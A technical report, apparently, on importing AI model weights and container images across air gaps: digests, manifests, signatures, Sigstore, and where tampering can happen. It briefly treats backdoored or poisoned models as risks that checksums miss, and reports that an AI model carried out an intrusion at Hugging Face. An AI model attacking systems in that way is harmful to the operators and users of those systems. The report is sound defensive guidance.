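# Importing AI model weights and container images into an air-gapped system: supply-chain risks and the limits of verification

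## How model weights and container images cross an air gap

An air-gapped computer network has no connection to the internet or to any other less trusted network. Governments, laboratories and companies use air gaps to protect secrets and dangerous machinery, and some of them now run AI models on air-gapped networks. Because these networks cannot download a model, staff have to obtain the files on an internet-connected computer (the connected side) and then move them to the air-gapped network (the isolated side). The air gap makes it hard for an outsider to steal data from the isolated side or send commands to it, but it does not protect against a file that someone altered before staff brought it in.

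An AI import into an air-gapped system consists mostly of model weights and container images. *Model weights* are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. A *container image* is a set of file layers that packages a program with everything it needs to run. Here, that program loads the weights and answers users' requests. Either one is an *artefact* when staff import it as a unit.

### Air gaps, controlled media and one-way gateways

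An air gap is usually defined, following *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), as a separation in which two systems have no physical connection and data passes between them only by hand, under human control. Shirey's example is a person who carries a disk across a room from one computer to another. Organisations that transfer data this way regularly use *controlled media*, which are storage devices that they own, label, log, scan and use only for these transfers.

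Some sites replace the person with a one-way gateway, also known as a data diode. *Data Diode*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines it as a device that lets data travel in only one direction. A second NIST entry, *unidirectional gateway*, adds that the hardware physically cannot send anything back to the source network, and that accompanying software copies databases and imitates the servers that programs normally connect to. The software has to imitate these servers because most network protocols wait for an acknowledgement from the receiver, which cannot travel back across a diode.

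A network with a diode does not strictly meet Shirey's definition, since a cable joins the two sides and nobody carries anything. The difference matters little for imports. An inward-pointing diode stops secrets from leaving by that route, but a poisoned file can enter through it as easily as on a disk.

Vendors also use the term more loosely. TechTarget counts "logical" air gaps as a type, meaning separation by encryption or access rules within a single network, while a summary from Broadcom warns that such logical segmentation is not physical isolation. The looser usage can mislead someone planning an import. *AI Inferencing in Air-Gapped Environments* (damocelj, 2026), a guide written for Microsoft, applies the word to a cloud cluster that cannot open outbound connections. The model reaches that cluster through a "jump box", a virtual machine that can reach both the internet and the shared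 drive from which the cluster loads its weights. An intruder who controlled the jump box could replace the weights without touching any media, a standing path that physical separation removes.

### Who runs AI in isolation, and why

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, the company's reasoning model at the time. This account is from Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), as quoted by van der Weij. At the end of August Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on a classified network on Venado, a supercomputer that three weapons laboratories share. Keating dates Venado's move to the secure network to August, so the model went in before the supercomputer was isolated.

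The US Defense Department is moving the same way on a larger scale. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude had been among the only language models approved for the department's classified networks, where it ran on platforms operated by Palantir and Amazon Web Services. According to *U.S. War Department Announces AI Agreements With Eight Leading Technology Companies* (Chowdhry, 2026), the department reached agreements on 1 May with eight more suppliers, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, for its two highest tiers of cloud classification. *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (Obis, 2026) gave no date for the models' arrival. Under such contracts, the suppliers probably do much of the importing. An organisation that does its own importing depends mostly on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

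Organisations isolate AI systems mostly because of concerns about data. In *Securing Intelligence*, a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) argue that a cloud provider can see all its clients' queries, and they cite the leak of Samsung's source code through ChatGPT. They also point to laws that restrict where personal data may go. They recommend air-gapped models for national defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure. damocelj reports similar priorities among financial clients and other regulated businesses.

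A newer reason comes from a July 2026 security incident at Hugging Face, which runs a large public site for sharing models. Its investigators wanted AI help reading the intruder's logs, but the safety filters of commercial models blocked the material because it contained real attack commands, so the investigators ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises other defenders to vet such a model and have it ready before they need it.

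A site may also import weights repeatedly. The three laboratories that share Venado have built a prototype model together, each training on data that it cannot easily share with the others. Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes how software exchanges the updated weights among the sites after each round of training and averages them, and the next round starts from the result. Each laboratory therefore imports weights in every round. The three had to settle their weight-transfer protocols in a memorandum of understanding before the project could work.

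### What has to come in besides the weights

The software that loads the weights also needs a configuration file, which gives the number and size of the model's layers, and a tokenizer, the table and rules that turn text into the numbered pieces the model operates on. A chat template combines the operator's instructions and the user's messages into a single text in the format the model requires. Some organisations also import adapters, small sets of additional weights that adjust a large model for a particular task. These files are much smaller than the model's own weights, but an attacker who can edit one of them can change what the model receives or how it responds without altering those weights.

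An inference server, such as the open-source program vLLM, loads the model onto graphics processors (GPUs) and handles requests. It normally arrives as a container image together with the GPU libraries it calls. The GPU driver is installed on the host machine, and damocelj treats installing it in an isolated cluster as a separate job that is complex and slow.

Most inference images contain no weights. On a connected network, the container downloads them when it starts, so one image can serve many models, but this download fails behind an air gap. damocelj describes two solutions. An administrator can build the weights into the image, which produces one very large artefact, or download them beforehand and store them on a drive that the container reads. With the second option, staff import and check the image and the weights separately, and can replace either without the other.

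The system that manages the containers adds more files to the import. SUSE, whose AI platform runs on the container manager Kubernetes, tells customers to host the images, deployment templates, a cache of models and the certificates that secure connections locally. An administrator must also copy in separate utility images for two set-up jobs. In practice, importing a model and its server means bringing in dozens of files from several publishers.

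### A worked example: 140 gigabytes in 30 files

Suppose that a laboratory wants to run an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters (another word for weights) on its isolated network. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is a real model of this size. The model page of jsulz, in *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-bigtensor*, gives 70.6 billion parameters in a number format that takes two bytes for each. The size follows directly:

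70.6 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 141 billion bytes, or about 140 GB.

PaddleNLP's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct Files* lists the weights as 30 numbered files in the safetensors format, mostly between 4 and 5 GB each, alongside a licence and several small files, including an 873-byte configuration file. The laboratory also needs one container image for inference.

An administrator starts on the connected side by downloading the model from a hosting site and the image from a container registry, a server that stores and distributes images. Cloudera's *Downloading and uploading Model Repositories for an air-gapped environment* (2025), a manual from a data-platform company, assigns this step to "specially networked hosts". It also instructs the administrator to install several command-line tools and fetch a transfer script from the code-sharing site GitHub. The tools and script also come from the internet,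 so the laboratory has to trust them too.

The files then go to a staging machine, a computer on the connected side of the gap where staff assemble and inspect everything before it crosses. There they can compare each file's *digest*, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the one the publisher or host displays, and check *signatures*, which show who vouched for a digest. They also run malware scanners and scanners made for model files. If the laboratory's GPUs cannot hold 140 GB, the staging machine is also a natural place to convert the model to a smaller format.

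After the checks, staff copy the 30 weight files, the small files and the image to a controlled drive and log the copy. A courier takes the drive across, or the staging machine sends the same files through a diode. On the isolated side, an administrator uploads the weights to internal storage and creates an entry for them in a model registry, the catalogue from which users and servers select models. The image goes into an isolated container registry. Cloudera's procedure follows this order, but its sample upload command includes an option that skips the check of the storage server's certificate. The same manual advises against using that option in production, and an administrator who copies the command unchanged loses one of the internal network's safeguards.

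In the last step, loading, the container starts, and the inference server reads the configuration, sets up the layers and copies the weights into GPU memory, usually across several processors. The model then answers requests from people who have probably never seen the earlier steps. Precision Federal, a contractor, advertises much the same sequence for classified sites: one-way transfer, a digest check, a scan and an entry in a registry. Because this is marketing copy, it is weaker evidence of actual practice at those sites than of what contractors offer.

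### Where someone could tamper with the files

Government guidance treats the whole AI supply chain as exposed. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) published joint advice on it with agencies from several countries, including the US National Security Agency, and New Zealand's cyber security centre released the same advice as NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). The advice divides the chain by component: data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and outside services. For an import across an air gap, it helps to divide the chain by place as well, because an attacker needs something different at each place.

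| Point on the path | What an attacker needs there |
|---|---|
| Training | A way to put chosen examples into the training data, or access to the training run |
| Publication | The publisher's account or signing key, or a lookalike name that importers mistake for the publisher's |
| Hosting | The ability to change stored files on the hosting site or container registry |
| Conversion by a third party | An altered copy in a convenient format, and importers who choose it over the original |
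| Staging machine | Control of one connected-side computer while the files are on it |
| Medium | Physical access to the drive, or control of a computer that writes to it |
| Isolated registry | An insider's permission to replace files, or malicious code already running on the isolated side |

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is relevant to the hosting row. According to Hugging Face, the intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on a processing machine, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company did not yet know which AI model was behind the attack, but Fortune (2026) later reported that OpenAI's models had carried it out. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models and verified that its container images and software packages were clean. The incident shows that an attacker can get deep into the production systems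 of a site that many importers depend on, but it is not an example of a poisoned model reaching users.

Someone who converts a model can alter it without breaking into any system. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is too large for many machines, so volunteers publish compressed versions that store each weight in fewer bits. mradermacher's collection, *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-GGUF*, includes copies of 26 to 38 GB, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the original size. Other users repackage models. jsulz merged the 30 files into one, and v2ray re-uploaded an earlier Meta model under a personal account, including the file *Llama-3-70B / model-00030-of-00030.safetensors*. Hugging Face displays a digest for v2ray's file, as it does for other large files, but the digest only identifies what v2ray uploaded. There is no reason to suspect any of these three users, but a laboratory that imports a converted copy relies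 on the person who converted it as well as on Meta. The laboratory cannot check a compressed file against Meta's digests, because the bytes are different.

The staging machine is easy to overlook because it sits outside the protected network. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that classified nuclear weapons systems stay on air-gapped networks, while data staging areas and AI training pipelines often operate in less restricted spaces. If an intruder changes a weight file after staff have checked it but before they copy it to the drive, only a fresh comparison on the isolated side can reveal the change.

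Broadcom lists removable media as the primary way to get past an air gap and includes insiders and supply-chain compromise among the other main risks. An insider is also the most likely threat to the isolated registry, where a single replaced model can reach every server that later loads it.

### Five questions about an imported file

The joint guidance recommends a range of protections for models. TechInformed lists them as secure file formats, trusted sources, performance tests, a registry of verified versions, and integrity checks such as digests and signatures. In a list like this the measures look like degrees of a single quality, as if a file became steadily "safer" with each one. They in fact bear on five separate questions, which the laboratory can put to its 140 GB model:

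1. Same bytes: are the files on the isolated side identical to the ones that the laboratory meant to import? A comparison of digests settles this, if the reference digest is itself genuine.
2. Known publisher: did Meta, or whoever the laboratory believes the publisher to be, vouch for these files? This is the work of a signature.
3. Known process: from what data and code, and on what systems, did someone make the model or the image? A signed provenance record can state this.
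4. No hidden code: will any of the files run unwanted instructions when a program opens or loads them? File formats and scanners bear on this question.
5. No hidden behaviour: do the weights contain a backdoor, meaning conduct that appears only under a particular condition? Only tests and analysis of the model itself can address this, and they give the least certain answer of the five.

A good answer to one question does not answer the others. Suppose an attacker slipped poisoned examples into the training data, and the publisher signed and released the model without noticing. The laboratory receives all 30 files intact, from the right company, with an accurate record of the training run and no executable code in them. The first four answers are satisfactory, but the model still has a backdoor. Conversely, a volunteer's compressed copy may be harmless even though its bytes match nothing Meta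 released and it carries no signature from Meta.

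## What a checksum proves

A checksum helps establish only whether two files are identical, byte for byte. The checksums that matter for security come from a *cryptographic hash function*, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a digest. SHA-256, the usual function for models and container images, produces a 256-bit digest, which software displays as 64 characters. The same file always produces the same digest, and changing a single bit of a 5 GB weight file produces a completely different one.

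Simpler checksums such as CRC-32 detect accidental corruption from causes like a faulty cable or a worn disk. They do not protect against deliberate changes, because an attacker can easily construct an altered file with the same checksum.

### Collisions and second preimages

There are far more possible files than digests, so some different files must share a digest. A hash function is secure if nobody can find such files in practice. NIST's *Hash Functions* lists three properties that an approved function should have:

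- *Preimage resistance*: given only a digest, nobody can find a file that produces it.
- *Second-preimage resistance*: given a file, nobody can find a different file with the same digest.
- *Collision resistance*: nobody can find any two different files that share a digest, even when free to choose both.

Preimage resistance matters little for an open-weight model because the hashed file is already public. Second-preimage resistance and collision resistance matter a great deal, and one takes an attacker more work to defeat than the other.

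Suppose that a digest has *n* bits. An attacker who must match one particular digest succeeds with probability 1 in 2ⁿ on each attempt, and so needs about 2ⁿ attempts. An attacker who wants any collision can compare every file with every other. A collection of *q* files contains about *q*²/2 pairs, so a match becomes likely once *q* is near the square root of 2ⁿ. For SHA-256, this gives:

collision: about 2¹²⁸ hashes

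second preimage: about 2²⁵⁶ hashes

Even the smaller number, 2¹²⁸ hashes, would take about ten trillion years on a machine that computed a billion billion hashes a second.

NIST lowers the second-preimage figure for long files, citing 2005 work by Kelsey and Schneier. SHA-256 processes a file in 64-byte blocks and updates an internal value after each one, and an attacker can try to match any of those intermediate values instead of the final digest. This reduces the work to about 2²³⁰ for a 5 GB file, which has about 2²⁶ blocks, and to about 2²²⁵ for a 140 GB file, but neither reduction makes a practical difference.

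An attacker who reaches the files after publication needs a second preimage, because someone else has already fixed the digest that the replacement must match. This applies to an intruder on the hosting site or the staging machine, and to a courier who swaps the drive. A collision is useful to someone who makes the original file. A dishonest supplier could prepare a harmless adapter and a malicious one with the same digest, submit the harmless one for review, and deliver the malicious one after the laboratory had approved the digest, and it would pass the laboratory's comparison.

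This is why MD5 and SHA-1, two older functions that some download pages still use, are no longer adequate. *Comparison of SHA functions* cites a fast 2013 collision attack on MD5 and the first collision for the full SHA-1, which Marc Stevens and colleagues announced in February 2017. NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011, disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013, and published a plan in December 2022 to end its remaining uses.

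Nobody has shown a practical second-preimage attack on MD5, so an MD5 digest would still reveal if a courier had swapped the file. But it doesn't protect against the file's maker, who could prepare two files with the same digest, so SHA-256 is the better choice and takes only minutes to compute.

### One digest for 30 files

The laboratory's 70-billion-parameter model has 30 weight files, and comparing 30 digests by eye invites mistakes. The usual remedy is a *manifest*, a text file that lists each file's name beside its digest. The laboratory then hashes the manifest itself:

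d₁ = SHA-256(file 1), …, d₃₀ = SHA-256(file 30)

D = SHA-256(manifest listing d₁ to d₃₀)

The manifest is about 3 kilobytes, and its 64-character checksum, D, covers all 140 GB. If someone changes one weight in file 17, that file's checksum, d₁₇, changes, which changes the manifest and therefore D. D is short enough to print on paper or read over the telephone.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends the same structure. It advises against treating a model's files separately, partly because the person checking would have to gather and verify many signatures. It also requires the manifest to have a fixed layout before anyone hashes it. Otherwise, two people who listed the same 30 digests in a different order would get different values of D. The model-signing format from OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, puts one signature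 over such a manifest.

The manifest should also list the small files. If it lists only the weights, it would not reveal an attacker's edit to the chat template or the configuration, because all 30 weight digests would still match. A simple comparison also won't reveal an extra file, since it checks only the files on the list. The checking program should therefore report any file in the folder that the manifest omits.

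How long this takes depends on the processor and the disk. The benchmarks for *sha256 simd*, an open-source hashing library, give 1,975 MB a second on a processor with special SHA instructions, and 514 MB a second without them. At the higher speed:

141,000 MB ÷ 1,975 MB per second ≈ 71 seconds

At the lower speed the same job takes about four and a half minutes. Both figures assume that the disk can deliver the data fast enough. The Eclectic Light Company's *Intel Macs can be much slower computing SHA-256 hashes* (2025) reports tests in which it could, with hashing running at between 17% and 48% of the speed at which the computers could read their internal drives. A portable hard drive that reads 150 MB a second would need about 16 minutes to deliver the model, however fast the processor.

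Sigstore, an open-source signing project, timed its own tool on a 14 GB model, a tenth the size of the laboratory's. Verification took 11.8 seconds on a 48-processor server, or 1.8 seconds when the tool split the work across processors. On a machine with two processors, it took about two minutes either way, probably because disk speed was the limit. At that rate, the laboratory's model would take about 20 minutes on a similar machine.

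The laboratory can therefore hash the files several times. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends verifying a model straight after download and again just before a program loads it. Each comparison covers only the bytes read at that moment, so an attacker may be able to change a file between the check and its use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes an online case in which a popular model library checked a repository's configuration in one request and loaded the model in a later one. Researchers at Zafran Security found that a change made in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the requests could escape the check. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in May 2026. In an air-gapped import, the gap between the check at the staging machine and the final load may last days.

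### Image digests and movable tags

A container image comes with its own manifest, which refers to a configuration file and to each layer. Under the Open Container Initiative's *OCI Content Descriptors*, part of the common standard for images, every reference from one part of an image to another includes the type, size and digest of the part it refers to. Quarkslab's *Digging into the OCI image specification* explains that the image's digest is a hash calculated from those digests, so editing one program in one layer changes both the layer's digest and the image's.

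Docker's *Image digests* describes an index that lists a separate image for each type of processor. The index and each image have their own digests. If an administrator records the index's digest but transfers only the image for the laboratory's servers, the digests will not match on the isolated side. The transfer log should therefore state whether the recorded digest belongs to the index or to an individual image.

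People more often refer to an image by a *tag*, a readable label such as "latest" or "v2.1". *Images*, a page in the documentation for the container manager Kubernetes, warns that a tag can move from one image to another, while a digest is fixed. Kubernetes uses "latest" when a request includes no tag. That tag only identifies the image that the publisher, or anyone with the publisher's password, last attached it to.

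Attackers exploited this in March 2026 through Trivy, a scanner that organisations use to look for vulnerabilities in container images and that a staging machine might well run. According to Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026), attackers used credentials stolen from its maker, Aqua Security, to publish images containing malware that could steal passwords and keys. Aqua cleaned up, but within hours the attackers had moved the "latest" tag back to malicious content, and two days later they uploaded more. An administrator who requested the scanner by that tag could have received a clean image or a malicious one, depending on when they requested it.

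A version tag is little better than "latest" because it can also be overwritten. Kubernetes advises administrators to replace "latest" with a meaningful version tag, a digest, or both, but a version tag alone is not sufficient. In April 2026, an attacker with valid credentials overwrote five existing tags of KICS, a tool that scans configuration files, including the version tag v2.1.20, according to Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks* (2026).

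It is safer to look up the tag's digest once, record it, and use it for the scan, the transfer and the deployment files on the isolated side. When an image name contains both a tag and a digest, Kubernetes uses only the digest to fetch the image. An insider could then not change which image the servers fetch by moving a tag in the isolated registry.

Some mismatches have innocent causes. Red Hat Developer (2025) warns that copying an image between machines can change its compression and therefore its digest. When Red Hat's copying tool, Skopeo, saves an image to a folder, the "oci" option may convert an older image to a newer format, which also changes the digest. The "dir" option avoids that risk.

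The Red Hat bug report *appliance should preserve digests for docker-image registry* describes this problem in the company's own software. An image on an installation disk no longer had the digest that a later step expected, because the copy command lacked an option to preserve it. Staff who see many harmless mismatches may start to accept them without investigating, so it is worth choosing a copying method that keeps digests unchanged.

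### "The digest matches, so the file is safe"

This inference is common, and it depends on three premises:

1. Nobody can make a different file with the same digest.
2. The expected digest reached the laboratory by a route that the attacker did not control.
3. The file was clean when the publisher computed its digest.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to show that the laboratory has the file the publisher released. Concluding that the file is safe also requires premise 3, and hashing provides no evidence for it.

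Premise 1 holds for SHA-256 but fails for MD5 when the supplier is dishonest. In practice, it also assumes that the computer making the comparison can be trusted. Malware on the staging machine could display the expected digest whatever the file contained, so it is worth repeating the comparison on a different machine across the gap.

Most everyday checks are weak on premise 2, that the digest itself arrived securely. The Open Container Initiative states that a digest can verify content from an insecure source if this condition holds. When a download page displays a digest beside the file, someone who can replace the file can usually replace the digest too, or the site recomputes it automatically from the new file. Comparing the digests will catch a damaged download but not a substitution. In a breach like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, an intruder with enough access could change files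 and displayed digests together.

A route is independent if the same attacker would have to break into it separately. The publisher might list the digests on its own website as well as on the hosting site, or confirm D by telephone. Another organisation that downloaded the model months earlier can compare its records, which would reveal a later replacement. Two web pages that the same employee edits with the same password count as one route. At the air gap, if the manifest travels on the same drive as the model, a compromised computer that writes to the drive can alter both, so staff should carry D across separately.

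The Trivy images are a hard case for premise 3 because each malicious image had a valid digest. An administrator who recorded that digest on 20 March and checked it at every later step into the isolated registry would have found a match each time. Docker advises users to refer to images by digest but adds that a digest does not show who built the image or from what source. A model poisoned during training presents the same difficulty, because the publisher computes the digest after the poisoning.

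The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance, updated in March 2026, also warns that checksums, hashes and signatures verify integrity only against the source, so they do not cover changes made before publication. It describes more thorough methods, which would record every change to a dataset since its creation, as still in development. Eight countries back the guidance: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

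Digests also suit the guidance's registry of verified models, since a digest ties each approval to exact bytes. If staff later learn that a version was bad, they can search for it by digest. Docker published the digests of three malicious Trivy images so that users could do this, and told them to check local copies and mirrors. The same advice applies to an isolated registry, but its administrators will only learn of such a list if somebody carries it in.

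### Converted copies need a new digest

*Quantising* a model, which means compressing its weights into fewer bits, produces files that no longer match the publisher's digests. Changing only the packaging has the same effect. The single-file version that jsulz made could contain the same numbers as Meta's release, and its digest would still match none of Meta's. Because digests don't measure how similar two files are, nobody can tell from the digest alone whether a conversion is faithful or malicious.

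If weights have only been repackaged, a program can open both versions and compare the numbers directly, one block of weights at a time. Quantised weights cannot be compared exactly with the original because quantisation discards information. The laboratory could quantise the original itself and compare the result with a volunteer's copy, but a different software version or setting may change the output. Once the laboratory has made its own copy, it also has little reason to import the volunteer's.

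A laboratory that converts a model should start a new record at that point:

1. Check the original files against the publisher's digests.
2. Write down the conversion program's version and digest, and every setting.
3. Run the conversion, and hash the output immediately.
4. Store the original's D, the details of the program and the new D in one entry, with the date and the name of the person responsible.

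The Coalition for Secure AI likewise requires a new signature for every derived model, including quantised ones. It wants each model signed as early as possible, because an insider could alter it before it is signed. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposed a common format for signed records that would include quantisation. That was an individual draft from a security vendor, due to expire on 2 October 2026, and it has little authority as a standard.

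The new digest D shows that the converted files have not changed since the laboratory made them. Tracing them to Meta now depends on the log entry and on the machine and program that converted them. If the machine or program was compromised, the laboratory has recorded the digest of a bad model.

The defences listed in the eight-nation guidance include pruning, compression and fine-tuning, which alter a model's weights and may disrupt malware hidden in them. The guidance does not mention that the publisher's digests cannot be used to verify the altered copy. A laboratory that wants both protections has to check the digests before altering the model.

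If staff convert the weights on the isolated side, they can compare all 30 original files with Meta's digests after the transfer, and a compromised staging machine cannot interfere with the conversion. However, they must carry in 140 GB instead of about 40, along with the conversion program, which needs its own checks.

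## What a signature proves when it is checked offline

A laboratory that relies on digests alone needs a trusted way to obtain each new model's digest. With signatures, staff obtain the publisher's public key once, by a route they trust, and can then use it to check every later release offline. A successful check proves that someone with the matching private key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the publisher still endorses them, which is hard to find out from an isolated network.

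### Signing and verifying step by step

The publisher first generates a pair of keys: a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. For the laboratory's 30-file model, the procedure is then:

1. The publisher makes the manifest and computes its digest, D.
2. A signing program computes a signature from D and the private key: σ = Sign(private key, D).
3. The publisher releases the model, the manifest and σ together.
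4. The laboratory hashes the manifest it received and runs Verify(public key, D, σ), which returns yes or no.
5. The laboratory hashes the model files and compares the results with the manifest.

Without the private key, nobody can in practice produce a σ that passes step 4 for a different manifest. Step 5 is just as important, because a program that stopped after step 4 would accept altered weights if they came with a genuine manifest.

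### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for these steps. One signature file covers the weights, the configuration, the tokenizer and anything else in the model's folder. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) takes such a file apart into three layers:

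- The *manifest* is the innermost layer. It follows a standard layout for signed claims, called an in-toto statement.
- The *envelope* holds the manifest and the signature together, so that nobody has to keep track of two files.
- The *bundle* is the outer layer. It adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a chain of certificates.

The signature is *detached*, meaning it is stored in a separate file beside the model and does not alter the weights. In Red Hat's demonstration, someone signs a small IBM model, deletes its configuration file and runs the check again. Verification fails, although the weights are intact.

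The person verifying can tell the tool to ignore certain paths. IBM tells users of its Granite models to exclude two items that the version-control program Git leaves in the folder. The signature does not protect anything on the ignore list, so staff should keep the list short and write it into the import procedure.

A publisher can sign in several ways, and each requires the laboratory to hold something different before the model arrives. A *certificate* is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular name.

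| Signing method | What the laboratory needs beforehand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key | The publisher's public key | The key has no name or expiry date, so the laboratory must record whose it is and how long to accept it |
| Self-signed certificate | The certificate itself | Anyone can make one in any name |
| Certificate from an authority | The authority's root certificate and the expected name | A break-in at the authority can produce a false certificate in the publisher's name |
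| Sigstore identity | Sigstore's trust root, the expected account and its login provider | Anyone who gets into the account can sign |

The bundle may include the publisher's public key, but an attacker who replaced the model could sign the replacement with a new key and put that key in the bundle. Staff must therefore compare the bundled key with a copy they obtained separately.

The same problem can arise with a key from a website. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to install the verification tool, download the model and its signature, and download NVIDIA's public certificate from an NVIDIA web address. If one staging machine does all of this, an intruder on it can replace the model, signature and certificate together, and the tool will still report success. The laboratory can prevent this by confirming the certificate's digest through another channel, storing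 the certificate on the isolated side and using that copy for every later NVIDIA import.

### Signatures on container images

The usual tools for signing container images are cosign, from the Sigstore project, and Notation, from the Notary Project. Both sign an image's digest. Sigstore's *Verifying Signatures* explains that cosign includes the digest in the signed data and by default checks that it matches the image. Users can turn this check off, but cosign then warns that it has not verified the claims. Notary Project's *Create a trust policy and verify artifacts* tells users to sign by digest, not by tag. Notation also lets the publisher set an expiry date for a signature.

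These signatures are normally stored in the registry next to the image, so someone can copy an image without its signature. Chainguard, a company that publishes container images, recommends using cosign's "save" and "load" commands to move both together.

### What Sigstore normally takes from the network

Sigstore lets a publisher sign by logging in, instead of guarding a signing key for years. Sigstore's *Security model* describes a signing program that generates a key pair in memory and never writes the private key to disk. The signer logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub, and Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, issues a certificate that ties the new public key to the account. The certificate stays valid only long enough to sign one artefact. The program signs the artefact, then sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, a public log that anyone can add to but nobody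 can remove entries from without detection. Rekor returns a signed timestamp.

A verifier checks that Fulcio issued the certificate, that the certificate names the expected account, that the signature matches the artefact, and that the timestamp falls within the certificate's short life. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* points out that anyone can still verify a model after the certificate has expired, because the timestamp in the log entry shows that the signer used the certificate before it expired.

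The login, the certificate request and the log entry all happen on the publisher's side. On a connected network, the verifier may also look up the log entry and fetch updates to Sigstore's own keys. Offline, staff can replace the lookup with the log's signed promise that it has included the entry, which can be stored in the bundle and checked against the log's public key. They cannot replace the key updates in the same way, because a file prepared today cannot include keys revoked later.

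Some publishers recommend a weaker method. Chainguard tells customers behind an air gap to verify its images with an option that ignores the log, and to skip the check against a second log if they cannot reach it. Both options have "insecure" in their names. Ignoring the first log discards the evidence of when the signer used the certificate. The verifier then has to either reject every expired certificate or accept one without knowing whether someone used it before it expired. If the publisher's signature includes the first log's promise, the laboratory should carry that promise in and check it.

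The log also lets publishers notice signatures that someone else made in their name. Sigstore warns that misbehaviour may go undetected if no third party monitors the logs. An isolated laboratory cannot monitor them continuously, so it depends on the publisher to do so and on someone to pass on any warning.

### What to carry across the gap

GitHub's *Verify attestations offline* lists four items needed to check GitHub's own signed build records offline: the verification program, the artefact, the bundle, and a *trusted root* file with the signing services' keys and certificates. The same items work for other Sigstore signatures. For a signature made with an ordinary key, the public key or the authority's root certificate replaces the trusted root. Staff also need a written note of which signer to expect, since the verification command requires this information.

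The trusted root file has no expiry date, and an outdated copy can cause two opposite errors. Sigstore's operators replace their keys a few times a year, after which the old file causes the tool to reject valid new signatures, which is annoying but harmless. The dangerous error occurs when the operators have revoked a key since staff made the file, because the tool continues to accept that key without warning. GitHub recommends making a new file for every import of newly signed material.

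A stranger can also register a repository name that its publisher has abandoned. In an offline check, GitHub's tool compares only the repository name recorded in the certificate at signing, so it cannot distinguish the stranger's repository from the publisher's. Each repository also has a permanent ID number, and a new repository gets a different one even if it reuses an old name. Staff can look up the right ID online and compare it with the one in the certificate.

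### How the first trust root gets in

Each of these checks starts from a key that the laboratory accepts without further proof. The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for distributing software and keys securely, does not cover how to establish that initial trust. It requires the client program to come with trusted root keys, which someone must have delivered by a separate route.

Sigstore uses TUF for its trust root. Five people from different companies and universities hold the root keys, which they created at a public ceremony. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, adding new top-level keys requires signatures from three of the five. Cosign has a copy of this root built in. A laboratory that trusts the built-in copy is trusting whoever supplied its cosign, because a tampered cosign could contain a tampered root.

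Published instructions often omit this point. Red Hat's *Verifying signed artifacts in an offline environment* tells an administrator to clone the trust root from the signing server, pack it into an archive, write the archive's checksum to a file, and carry both files across the air gap. The sample command explicitly allows the tool to download the root file from the same server. Because the checksum comes from the same machine as the archive, it gives no protection against an intruder who controlled that machine or the server.

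One solution is for two staff members to obtain the root file over separate networks, compare the digests of their copies, and install the file by hand on the isolated side. They only have to do this once if later root files can be verified through a chain of signatures back to the first, which TUF's rules allow.

A site can also sign for itself. Staff check the publisher's signature on the way in, then sign the approved manifest with the laboratory's own key, and the isolated servers accept only that key. An insider who replaces a file in the isolated registry now needs the laboratory's private key as well. Petrov (2026), in *Sigstore in an Isolated Environment*, describes running a full private Sigstore for container images, with its own certificate authority, logs and TUF server. Most of the trouble came from distributing the trust root:

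- One candidate TUF server made new root keys every time it restarted, and several copies of it could each have ended up with a different root.
- The server that Petrov chose recorded digests with a hash function that cosign could not use when he added files through its standard command.
- Kyverno, a program that blocks unapproved containers, reported that it had set up the trust root successfully but had not fetched any of the files in it, so it refused to start a correctly signed container.

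Petrov wrote a fix for Kyverno, which the project accepted. The check had failed safely by blocking good software, but such failures give administrators a reason to turn it off. For a laboratory that imports a few models a year, an ordinary key pair kept on a hardware device is probably enough, and it needs much less maintenance.

### Freshness

None of the checks so far establishes that a version is current. Suppose a publisher released an inference image in January, found a serious flaw in it, and released a corrected one in March. Anyone who controls the registry or the staging machine can still supply the January image in April, and its digest, signature and signer's name will all pass. The Update Framework's *Security* calls this a *rollback* attack and treats freshness as a requirement separate from integrity. In a *freeze* attack, the attacker keeps presenting files the client already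 has, so the client doesn't detect newer ones. A *mix-and-match* attack combines files that the publisher never offered together.

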